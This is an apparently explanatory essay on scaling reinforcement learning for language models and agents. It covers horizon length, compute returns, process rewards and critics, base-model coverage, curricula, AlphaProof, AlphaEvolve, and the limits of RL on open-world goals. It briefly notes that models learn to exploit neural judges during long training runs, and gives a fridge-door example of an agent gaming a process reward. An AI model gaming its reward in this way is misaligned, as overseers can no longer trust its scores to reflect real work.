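Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested part of this assumption in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. Their agent labelled images of handwritten digits and immediately received 1 for a correct label or 0 for a wrong one. Each image was independent of the last, so an action affected only its own reward. They then made credit assignment harder by having the learning method credit each action with later rewards too, over horizons of 1 to 256 steps. Lengthening the horizon added irrelevant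 reward to the signal without changing the task.

Their theory predicts that the variance of the policy gradient is approximately

$$\Sigma + \Pi\left(h+\frac{1}{h}-2\right)$$

where h is the horizon. Σ is the noise inherent in the task and Π measures the noise from crediting the wrong actions. At h = 1, the bracket is zero and only the inherent noise remains. For longer horizons, the second part grows almost in proportion to h. A learner can offset twice the variance by using twice as many samples per update, so the total number of samples should also be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon.

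The number of samples needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this pattern closely, though less so for short horizons and larger models. Suppose a task needs a million samples plus 10,000 for each step of the horizon. Extending the horizon from 1 step to 100 roughly doubles the total, and so does extending it from 10,000 steps to 20,000. Cotra's multiplier is therefore about right for very long horizons and too pessimistic for short ones.

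Hilton and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out other difficulties that Cotra included in H. Their agent got a reward at every step and never had to explore. In real long tasks, rewards may also be rare, so the amount of training needed could rise much faster than their formula predicts. They also say it's unclear whether the fixed part ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks.

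According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's forecast of human-level AI in the 2050s went wrong mostly because training methods improved much faster than she assumed. Counting these improvements, the computation available for training grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. At the faster rate, developers can make up for a thousandfold longer horizon in about three years, compared with more than five at the slower one. This makes the horizon less important for the forecast, but it doesn't test whether the computation needed for training rises in proportion to the horizon.

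### What does more computation buy?

If each attempt teaches little, developers can still run more of them. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates how much this helps, using charts OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. The charts show accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. Letting o1 think 100 times longer raised its accuracy from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training computation.

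Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more text training. Other researchers had found that about 1,000 times more thinking gives a similar improvement. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does, so the same improvement would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

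Early gains still took little extra computation because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, reinforcement learning used only 3.75% as much computation as text training. Once the two use equal amounts, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training computation by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord concluded that the gains available for little extra computation had almost run out. Developers have since released much stronger models, but they publish too little to show how much of the improvement came from larger reinforcement learning runs.

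Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer thinking is often the cheaper way to improve results on problems a model can already solve. But it cautions that the 10,000-fold figure is uncertain, because Ord had to read it from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost. Better algorithms and training tasks could have made it considerably more efficient since then.

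More detailed evidence comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) training language models, mostly on mathematics. The pass rate R on new problems followed an S-shaped curve as computation C increased:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

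The pass rate starts at R₀ and levels off at A. C_mid is the amount of computation that achieves half the possible gain, and B controls how steep the climb is. With R₀ = 0.3, A = 0.6 and B = 1, the pass rate reaches 0.45 at C_mid, 0.573 with ten times as much computation and 0.597 with a hundred times as much, so the last tenfold increase adds only 0.024. Ord's straight lines are probably the middle of such curves, so they may not continue far in either direction.

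Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and accurately predicted its results up to 100,000. The ceiling A depended on the method. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, while changes such as the order of the training problems mostly affected how quickly a run approached it. Some methods that did better in small runs had lower ceilings. A larger model also reached a higher ceiling, so one model's ceiling isn't the limit of the method.

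Researchers can predict the results of larger training runs only within limits. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the S-curve and a simple logarithmic curve both fit existing data very well. Predictions up to twice the computation were highly reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning, where training is noisier. In two game environments, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used small runs to predict the results of runs up to 100 times larger, in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*.

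### Rewarding the steps

Developers can also try to get more feedback from each attempt by scoring intermediate steps (a *process reward*) rather than only the final result (an *outcome reward*). However, process rewards can distort the goal. For example, an agent that earns a point each time it opens a fridge can score higher by repeatedly opening and closing the door than by cooking dinner.

Schulman and colleagues describe a known way to avoid this, called reward shaping. The designer gives every situation a score Φ and rewards each step by the change in that score, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s and s′ are the situations before and after the step and γ is the discount factor. Opening the fridge then earns a point and closing it loses one, so the extra rewards cancel out over a loop, apart from a small effect of discounting. The best policy stays the same, but training may become slower if Φ is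 a poor guide to progress.

A critic can give feedback on steps without anyone writing such a score. *The Variance of Thought* shows why that can help with long tasks. A critic can turn a product of survival chances into a sum of smaller changes, which takes far fewer attempts to estimate if the critic is accurate.

In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate critics are in practice, using critics trained with PPO on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They stopped an agent partway through a task, had it try several different next actions, and continued several times from each one to see which led to the best results. They then checked whether the critic ranked the actions in the same order. The critic did reasonably well near the end of a task, but its rankings were close to chance for early steps, where feedback from the final result is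 also noisiest.

Their method, SCALE, trains the critic to predict both the expected reward and the probability that the task will eventually succeed. An action gets extra credit if it raises this probability and loses credit if it lowers it. Later changes in the probability are blended in as in the λ formula. The method also checks the success predictions against actual results. If the predictions are no better than guessing the average success rate, the extra credit falls to zero and training relies on the ordinary critic.

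The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter model to compare SCALE with other methods, including BEACON, which comes from the paper on milestone-guided learning. ScienceWorld is a set of simulated science experiments.

| Method | Where credit comes from | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Final result only | 77.6% | 49.1% | 66.1% |
| PPO | Ordinary critic | 80.4% | 24.0% | 68.7% |
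| BEACON | Milestones within the task | 94.5% | 64.3% | 79.7% |
| SCALE | Ordinary critic and predicted success | 97.4% | 66.5% | 83.8% |

SCALE beat the best earlier method by 2 to 4 percentage points on each benchmark. The gap between BEACON and GRPO is much larger (14 to 17 points), so having finer credit seems to matter more than which of these two methods provides it. PPO's result on ScienceWorld shows that an ordinary critic can be worse than none. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) improved results on ALFWorld and WebShop without a critic, by combining credit for whole attempts with comparisons between individual steps.

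Liu and colleagues also tested SCALE with parts removed. On a benchmark where models call software tools, the full method scored 51.75%. The score fell to 46.25% when the critic still predicted success but the policy received no credit from those predictions. It fell to 39.75% when the policy received credit only for the immediate change in predicted success (λ = 0), so relying too heavily on the critic's step-by-step estimates was worse than not using them for credit at all. With success prediction removed entirely, SCALE scored 43.25%, still well above PPO's 36.25%, so some of its advantage over PPO probably comes from other differences in training.

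## Why do language models need fewer attempts?

Because one attempt provides so little information, reinforcement learning works better when it starts from a policy that sometimes succeeds. Language models get such a policy from training on text. A model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer once in 10^50 attempts. A *base model*, which has been trained on text but not with reinforcement learning, writes grammatical sentences, addresses the question and imitates methods from the worked solutions in its training data. Most of its attempts are plausible, and on many problems some are correct.

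Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the base model in DeepSeek's experiments got 15.6% right in the 2024 competition. If every problem had that pass rate, 93% of groups of 16 attempts would include at least one correct answer. Real pass rates vary, so the hardest problems may still give no signal, but training can begin with the others.

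### Training against a verifier

A *verifier* is an automatic check that says whether an answer is right. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one. In programming, it can run the model's code on a set of tests. DeepSeek turned its base model into the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by repeating four steps:

1. The model receives 32 questions, with an instruction to write out its reasoning first and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers.
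2. It writes 16 responses to each question.
3. A program gives each response one reward for a correct answer and another for using the markers properly. The two rewards have equal weight.
4. GRPO compares each response with the others in its group and adjusts the model.

Nobody checked the reasoning or supplied worked solutions to copy. DeepSeek also avoided using a second neural network to judge the responses, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training runs.

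DeepSeek's training run lasted 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million responses. AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn chess, but it started from random play. A response can also be much longer than a chess game. DeepSeek first limited responses to 32,768 tokens, then doubled the limit after 8,200 updates, when accuracy and response length both jumped.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the single-attempt score as 71.0%, the figure in the first version of DeepSeek's paper.

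The responses grew longer during training, although the reward did not depend on length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. It also mixed English and Chinese, which made its reasoning hard to read. For the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained the model on thousands of readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language. The language reward slightly lowered the model's scores.

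### New skills or sharper ones?

R1-Zero may have improved because it learned new ways to solve problems, or because it became more reliable at using methods the base model already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second explanation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large k also counts problems that the model solves only rarely.

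The researchers compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts gradually fell.

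A simple case shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves problems A and B 5% of the time each. Training raises its pass rate on A to 90% but lowers it to zero on B, so average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only A.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores at large k, so Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model solved 25 of the hardest problems at least once, and for 24 of them it produced valid reasoning at least once. The programming results followed the same pattern, and code rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. The base models also gave high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote, so they could have produced those solutions without the extra training.

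By this measure, reinforcement learning had not made the models fully reliable. With each of the six training algorithms tested, the trained model's accuracy with one attempt was more than 40 percentage points below what the base model could solve in 256. By contrast, a small model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts tested, because those solutions contained methods that the small model had not found by itself.

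Yue and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the narrowing. Making the trained model's responses as varied as the base model's helped a little, and so did training with 32 responses per question instead of 8, but the base model still scored higher at large k. They did not settle whether the result would change with much longer training or on tasks in which a model acts over many turns.

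Whether training has taught a model a new skill or sharpened an old one also depends on how many attempts count as realistic. The researchers note that, given enough attempts, even random typing would produce every correct solution. A model with a 50% chance of getting each step right completes a 20-step task about once in a million attempts. If training raises that chance to 99%, the model will succeed 82% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, yet the model can now do a task that was practically out of reach. But reinforcement learning on the whole task would rarely have produced a success to learn from, so the model would have to practise the steps in some other way.

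### Coverage and the base-model barrier

Theorists have tried to work out how the cost of learning depends on the base model. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use a quantity called the *coverage coefficient*:

$$C = \max_{x,\,y}\;\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π*(y | x) is the probability that the best policy gives response y to question x, and π_base(y | x) is the base model's probability of giving the same response. If the best policy gives a response 80% of the time and the base model gives it 0.08% of the time, the ratio is 1,000. C is roughly the number of responses you would have to draw from the base model to get a good one by chance.

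Foster and colleagues separately count how many responses the learner has to generate and how many it needs scored. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm must generate a number of responses that grows at least in proportion to C. The number scored can be much smaller. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, a learner can estimate the weights from a modest number of well-chosen examples, though it still has to generate many responses to find them. This could help where responses are easy to generate but expensive to score, as with a laboratory test.

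Ordinary methods don't reduce the number of attempts in this way because they score whatever the current policy produces. The researchers designed an algorithm that does, but their proof covers only a simplified model in which training adjusts a set of weights on fixed features and penalises the policy for moving away from the base model.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, studied the policy gradient itself. In their model, each question has exactly one correct answer, a sequence of N tokens with k possibilities for each. If the base model gives that answer with probability α, a version of the policy gradient can bring the error down to ε using about

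$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

reward checks, leaving out constants and logarithms. The margin γ measures how clearly the model's features separate the right next token from the wrong ones. When α is small, 1/α dominates, so a tenfold rarer answer costs about ten times as much to learn.

If the base model does no better than random typing, α is 1/k^N and the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the answer. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base-model barrier, and they prove that no algorithm that learns only from final scores can avoid it in the worst case. Scoring every token removes the barrier, just as a combination lock is easy to open if it clicks at each correct digit.

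| What the learner has | The cost grows with | Example with k = 32 and N = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| A final score, and a base model that is right with probability α | 1/α | 1,000 if α is 0.001 |
| A final score, and a base model no better than random | k^N | About 5 × 10^192 |
| A score after every token, even with a random base model | N × k | 4,096 |

The researchers tested this on an artificial task of the size in the table, with 32 types of question. After supervised learning, the model's probability of answering correctly was below 10^-12 for four of the types. They trained it further for 4,000 updates of 1,024 attempts each. When the model received a score only at the end of each attempt, it made no progress on those four types. This was expected, because four million attempts with probabilities that low will almost certainly all fail. When it received a score after every token, its average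 probability of answering those types correctly rose.

The model's worst questions therefore determine how many attempts it needs to reach high accuracy. To be right on 99% of questions, it has to learn nearly all of those where α is smallest. More text training helps by raising α, but Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that this help is limited. In their setting, by the time supervised learning has raised the model's odds on the hardest questions above chance, the model is already about as accurate as reinforcement learning was supposed to make it.

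These results rest on the strong assumptions that only the model's last layer learns and that some setting of its weights separates every right token from the wrong ones. Real mathematics problems have many correct solutions in different words, so a model is far more likely to find one of them than to produce one exact sequence. Token-by-token scores are also much harder to get than final ones, because judging whether every partial answer is on track nearly requires having the answer. The exponential number of attempts is a worst case, in which practice on questions the model can answer does little for the ones it can't. On real tasks, practice on easier questions often helps with harder ones.

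### When every attempt fails

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book on training language models with one or a few processors, describes an early run whose reward was exactly 0.000 for 156 updates in a row. The task was far beyond the base model, so every attempt failed and the model learned nothing. On a chart, the run looked the same as one that was slow to start.

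Verma fixed the problem by starting with an easier task and gradually increasing the difficulty. He now checks that early groups contain both successes and failures, and decides in advance when to stop a run that doesn't produce both. A few hundred attempts are enough for this check, because if 300 attempts all fail, the pass rate is probably below 1%.

A model can get zero reward even when the task isn't too hard for it. In another of Verma's runs, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it failed every time because a limit of 256 tokens cut off all its responses before they reached an answer. When he raised the limit to 1,024, only about 3% of responses were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of about 3 by the end of the run.

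In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built long problems by chaining short ones from GSM8K, using each answer in the next question. In one chain, a babysitter who earns $12 an hour works for 50 minutes and makes $10. A wallet costs ten times that amount, and a girl who has half the price and receives $45 from her family needs $5 more. The 5 then becomes the number of pages in a letter that a man writes to each of two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. The model got a reward only if this last number was right.

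A 3-billion-parameter model was trained on single problems first, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 updates at each length.

| Problems in the chain | Expected if errors were independent | Before training | With gradually longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 35.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 57% | 20.1% | 37.8% (after the third stage) |
| 4 | 47% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 39% | 3.6% | 9.8% |

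The model solved 83% of single problems, so it should have done much better on chains if its success on each problem were independent of the others. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require additional skills, such as keeping track of earlier results. Training on single problems alone raised accuracy on chains of two problems to only 39.4%.

Each stage also made the next one easier to learn. After practice on chains of up to three problems, the model solved 15.6% of four-problem chains, up from 6.7% originally, even though it hadn't yet trained on any chains that long. If all four-problem chains were equally hard, the share of 16-attempt groups with at least one success would rise from 67% to 93%.

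Training only on chains of five did not improve accuracy on long chains, and neither did an equal amount of training on a random mixture of lengths. The researchers attribute the first failure to a lack of successes. But at a pass rate of 3.6%, nearly half of all groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success if the chains were equally hard, so other causes may have contributed. The gradual approach also improved accuracy on problems that were not chained together, to as much as 2.06 times the original on harder mathematics benchmarks.

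**Changing the form of the question.** In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) collected problems that a model had failed 64 times out of 64. They rewrote each problem with four answer choices, with ten, and with part of the answer filled in, such as "1__" for 101. The model still had to work out and write the full answer. With four choices, accuracy rose from zero to 33.8%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

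Most of those successes could therefore have been guesses, but they gave the model something to learn from. During training, each problem began in its four-choice form and moved to the next form once the model got at least half of its attempts right. Accuracy on the original hard problems, without choices or hints, rose by 10.1 percentage points for a Qwen model and 8.6 for a Llama model. Training on the same problems with ordinary GRPO achieved little. Across six benchmarks, the method beat the next best by an average of 4.7 points for the Qwen model and 3.2 for the Llama model.

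**Using reference solutions.** Many difficult problems come with a solution by a human expert, but training a model to copy those solutions can work badly. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead showed a model part of the solution as a hint and had it write a full solution of its own. Before starting reinforcement learning, they trained the model on the correct results and on correct solutions it had found without help.

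Their training set had 4,428 olympiad problems, and they used this method on those that the model solved in fewer than a quarter of 16 attempts. On three competition benchmarks, the model prepared this way learned faster and finished with higher accuracy than one that went straight to reinforcement learning. Training the model to copy the human solutions directly gave much weaker results, even after reinforcement learning. A model prepared only on correct solutions it had found without hints improved faster early in training, but finished with lower accuracy than the model that had received hints.

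All three groups report gains that conflict with the findings of Yue and colleagues. The model trained on chains outperformed its starting model at up to 128 attempts per problem, and Chen and colleagues also found improvements in pass@k. The most direct conflict comes from Wu and colleagues, who drew 1,024 responses per problem and found that even ordinary reinforcement learning, without hints, raised pass@k over a wide range of k. They suggest that the results differ because they started from a different model and used more attempts in training: 64 responses per question, compared with 8 in most of Yue and colleagues' training runs.

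All three groups started with models already trained to follow instructions, whereas Yue and colleagues mostly used base models for their mathematics tests, so the results are not fully comparable. The earlier training may have made some correct solutions rarer, and reinforcement learning could have been recovering them. But Yue and colleagues also found the narrowing when they tested instruction-trained models on programming, so the starting point can't explain the whole disagreement.

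Failing 64 times doesn't prove that a problem is outside a model's reach either. A model with a 1% pass rate will fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time. The model could probably solve some of the "unsolvable" problems, but only rarely, and theory predicts that learning such problems takes about 1/α attempts. The experiments show that the limit Yue and colleagues found isn't fixed. Training on tasks in a suitable order can raise α on problems where direct training would stall, and the model can then learn from its own attempts.

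### AlphaProof: practising for a single problem

Sometimes the goal is to solve one particular problem, and no set of slightly easier versions exists. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a way to create such a set in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, AlphaProof, is based on AlphaZero and writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. It first learned by trying to prove millions of problems that another program had translated into Lean from ordinary mathematical language.

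For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains while it is working on the answer. It generates millions of variants of the problem, tries to prove them and learns from its successes. A variant might cover a special case or add an assumption that makes the proof shorter. A nearly complete proof of the original problem earns no credit, but some of the variants are likely to be easy enough for AlphaProof to prove. Learning to prove those can make slightly harder ones possible, until it has a realistic chance of proving the original.

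At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest of the competition. With AlphaGeometry, a separate system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems and earned a silver-medal score, according to Nature Asia (2025). AI systems have since proved far harder results.

The method took a lot of time. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* reports that people first translated the competition problems into formal mathematical language by hand. The systems then solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days to solve others, while human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

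Lean can check a proof of any statement written in its language, including one that nobody has proved before. AlphaProof could therefore invent millions of its own exercises and get a reliable score for every attempt. A program that compares final answers could not have scored these exercises, because it works only on questions whose answers someone already knows.

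## What do open-world goals lack that games have?

*Open-world goals*, such as founding a company or choosing a research topic, are goals people pursue in the real world, where attempts are slow and hard to repeat and there is no agreed score. No program can check a business plan or a choice of topic the way Lean checks a proof.

### Two lists of conditions

Two AI researchers, Jason Wei and Andrej Karpathy, wrote the best-known lists of what makes a task trainable. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei begins by observing that some answers are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku, for example, takes many tries to solve but only moments to check. Other answers are easier to propose than to check. Anyone can suggest a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for most people.

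His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He gives five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely matches the quality of the solution.
5. The score is graded, so it can rank many solutions to the same problem.

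Karpathy's *Verifiability* gives three conditions for practicing a task. The task must be resettable, so the learner can start again; efficient, so the learner can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning an automatic process can score each attempt. Hassabis's criteria for scientific problems also include a clear objective, but they don't include being able to start again.

Wei notes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because there are few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with. As Wei also notes, a benchmark that failed those conditions would be unlikely to become popular.

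Neither list mentions the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. A 12-digit lock that gives no hints about partly correct codes meets Wei's first four conditions, but opening it by trial and error can take a trillion tries. Wei suggests that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples can provide the graded score in his fifth condition. That works only if the learner solves some of the examples, because an average of zero doesn't show it which attempts were better.

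### AlphaEvolve

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a process modelled on natural selection:

1. A person describes the problem, supplies a simple starting program and writes an *evaluator*, which is code that scores any candidate.
2. A language model takes some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions.
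3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The system stores the programs with their scores and returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve's improvements accumulate in its stored programs, while the language model's parameters stay the same. This makes it a search method, not reinforcement learning of the kind that trained AlphaZero, but it depends just as heavily on a clear score and on attempts that take little compute.

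One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. A computer can check in moments whether the pieces overlap and how large the outer hexagon is. It gets the same answer every time, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon scores slightly better. The problem meets all of Wei's and Karpathy's conditions.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports tests on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. A scheduling rule it discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

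A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) added results from industry. A logistics company improved its routes by 10.4%, saving more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage, work that had taken people months.

A program can calculate the length of a real-world delivery route without anyone driving it. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* makes such a calculation a strict requirement for AlphaEvolve, which cannot search for better solutions if a person has to judge the quality of each one.

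Writing the evaluator can also be hard. Google DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments with AlphaEvolve in hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions.

### Five tasks compared

The table applies these conditions to five tasks. The time for the test suite comes from *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, which gives averages of 6.7 to 17.7 minutes per task for several coding agents. The entries for companies and research directions are rough because neither has a standard definition of a single attempt.

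| Condition | Chess | Passing a test suite | Clinical trial | Founding a company | Choosing a research direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per attempt | About 3 seconds | 7 to 18 minutes | Often years | Usually years | Years, sometimes decades |
| Attempts available | 44 million in AlphaZero's training | As many as the computers allow | A few per drug | A few per founder | A few per career |
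| Starting again | Instant | Instant | Needs new patients | Market and founder have changed | Field has moved on |
| Agreed score | Yes | Yes, but tests can miss faults | Mostly, if chosen beforehand | Partly | Rarely |
| Noise in the score | Low | Low | Moderate; more patients reduce it | High | High |
| Credit for partial progress | None from the result | Share of tests passed | Size of the effect | Sales and customers | Early results, often unreliable |

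Chess doesn't meet every condition either. Its score is crude, because a game can end only in a win, a draw or a loss. AlphaZero made up for this with a search that supplied a training target for every move, and by playing tens of millions of games. A founder also gets a crude score, but can't get a target for every decision or make tens of millions of attempts.

### Slow results and few attempts

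Engineers face many of the same obstacles when they apply reinforcement learning to machines and online services. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine, including scarce data, delayed rewards, safety limits and unclear goals. A follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), defines each challenge mathematically and tests its effect on leading algorithms in simulated control tasks.

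Some real systems take one action an hour, and others one every few months. The reward for an advertisement or a course of drug treatment can also take months to arrive. More computing power can help an agent learn more from each result, for example by training a better critic, but it doesn't make a patient recover faster or a customer decide sooner.

Having few attempts is a separate problem. A plant breeder might test 10,000 varieties in one season but can use the results only once a year. A rocket launch takes minutes, but launches are so expensive that engineers get few of them. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that there is often only one copy of a real system, so a learner can't practise on thousands of copies at once as it can with a game.

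More computing power does provide more attempts when the attempts run on a computer. One coding agent in the table cost $0.44 per task. At that price, a million attempts would cost $440,000, and a thousand agents in parallel would finish them in about five days. A company could spend the same money on a million business plans, but it wouldn't learn which of them would succeed.

In drug development, institutions get more attempts than any one person, but still not many. About one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, so a company that starts trials of 20 drugs can expect about two successes, and the process typically takes more than a decade.

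### Harm that cannot be undone

A program learning chess can try a move that looks worse than the best one it has found, and at worst it loses a game. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write that real systems have no separate training environment, so the learner must perform acceptably and stay safe while it is still learning.

Records of past operation only partly solve this problem. Competent operators avoid dangerous situations, so their records contain few examples of what causes an accident. In *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Stefan Riezler of Heidelberg University describes a similar gap in online services. A commercial translation service normally shows each user its best guess, because trying others would mean showing worse translations. The company then never learns how users would have reacted to the alternatives.

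Companies and medical trials have the same problem, with higher stakes. A founder can't repeatedly bankrupt a firm to learn its limits, and doctors can't give patients a treatment they expect to fail just to make the data more varied. More computing power can help a system evaluate an action before taking it, but the evaluation is only as accurate as the system's model of the consequences.

### A world that changes between attempts

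The rules of chess stayed the same throughout AlphaZero's training. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe four ways the real world differs from chess. The learner's actions change the world, as when a recommendation system shapes its users' tastes. Outside conditions change, the people in charge revise their goals, and situations arise that never came up in training. The learner can never return to exactly the same situation, because its history now includes everything that has happened since.

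Learning depends on how many attempts the learner can make before the world changes. A system that gets thousands of results a day can adapt to a market that changes every month. If a company takes seven years to succeed or fail, the market may have changed completely before the founder has a result. Copying a successful company also fails if that company has already won the customers.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, a survey by Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), identifies change and limited interaction as the two main obstacles for systems that deal with people. One example is HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that suggests when to take a walk. It began with inactive adults in the American Midwest, then moved to people with high blood pressure in the Northwest, and later to people with obesity in the Southwest. Each group differed from the one before, so the earlier data only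 partly applied. The system also has few chances to learn from each person, and someone who receives too many badly timed messages may delete the app.

Combining data from many users lets an advice system learn faster, but pushes its advice toward what suits the average person. More computing power speeds up retraining after conditions change, but it doesn't supply data about the new conditions before they exist.

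### No agreed score

The rules of chess define a win, but people can disagree about whether a company has succeeded. Suppose plan A scores 10 for profit and 2 for public benefit, and plan B scores 6 and 8. If profit gets 70% of the weight, A wins by 7.6 to 6.6. If the two count equally, B wins by 7 to 6. More computing power could help find better plans for either weighting, but it couldn't determine which weighting is right.

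Engineers have to decide how to weight different goals even when they understand the machine well. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), which draws on a real installation at a research factory, lists reward weighting as a difficulty, along with delayed rewards and dependence on a simulation. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend measuring each goal separately and checking results for the worst-off users, because a good average can hide a serious failure.

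The score may also disappear once a system leaves the laboratory. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. In the factory, instruments can measure how well it does in every test, but in a home it gets occasional feedback at best.

### No credit for partial progress

A company produces results along the way, such as a working product, a first customer and growing sales. These are useful, but a company can win customers quickly by selling below cost and then fail. Research often gives even less guidance, because an experiment can fail in the same way whether the idea behind it is hopeless or one step from working.

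More computing power helps with this obstacle if attempts take little time and effort to run, because the learner can search more widely until something succeeds. But with ten options at each step, ten times as much computing power lets the learner search only one step further without feedback.

### People face the same limits

Human experts also need good feedback. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment and Gary Klein studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) the two psychologists agreed on when people should trust an expert's intuition. The environment must have regular patterns that make events predictable, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them.

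A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, so an experienced commander can learn the signs. Future share prices are much harder to predict from public information, so years of picking shares may not produce real skill. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure of an intuition when neither condition holds.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments *kind* when feedback is prompt and accurate, and *wicked* when it is missing, late or misleading. His best-known example is a doctor in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for predicting typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. He was usually right, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was probably infecting them himself, and seeing more patients would only have made him more confident in his predictions.

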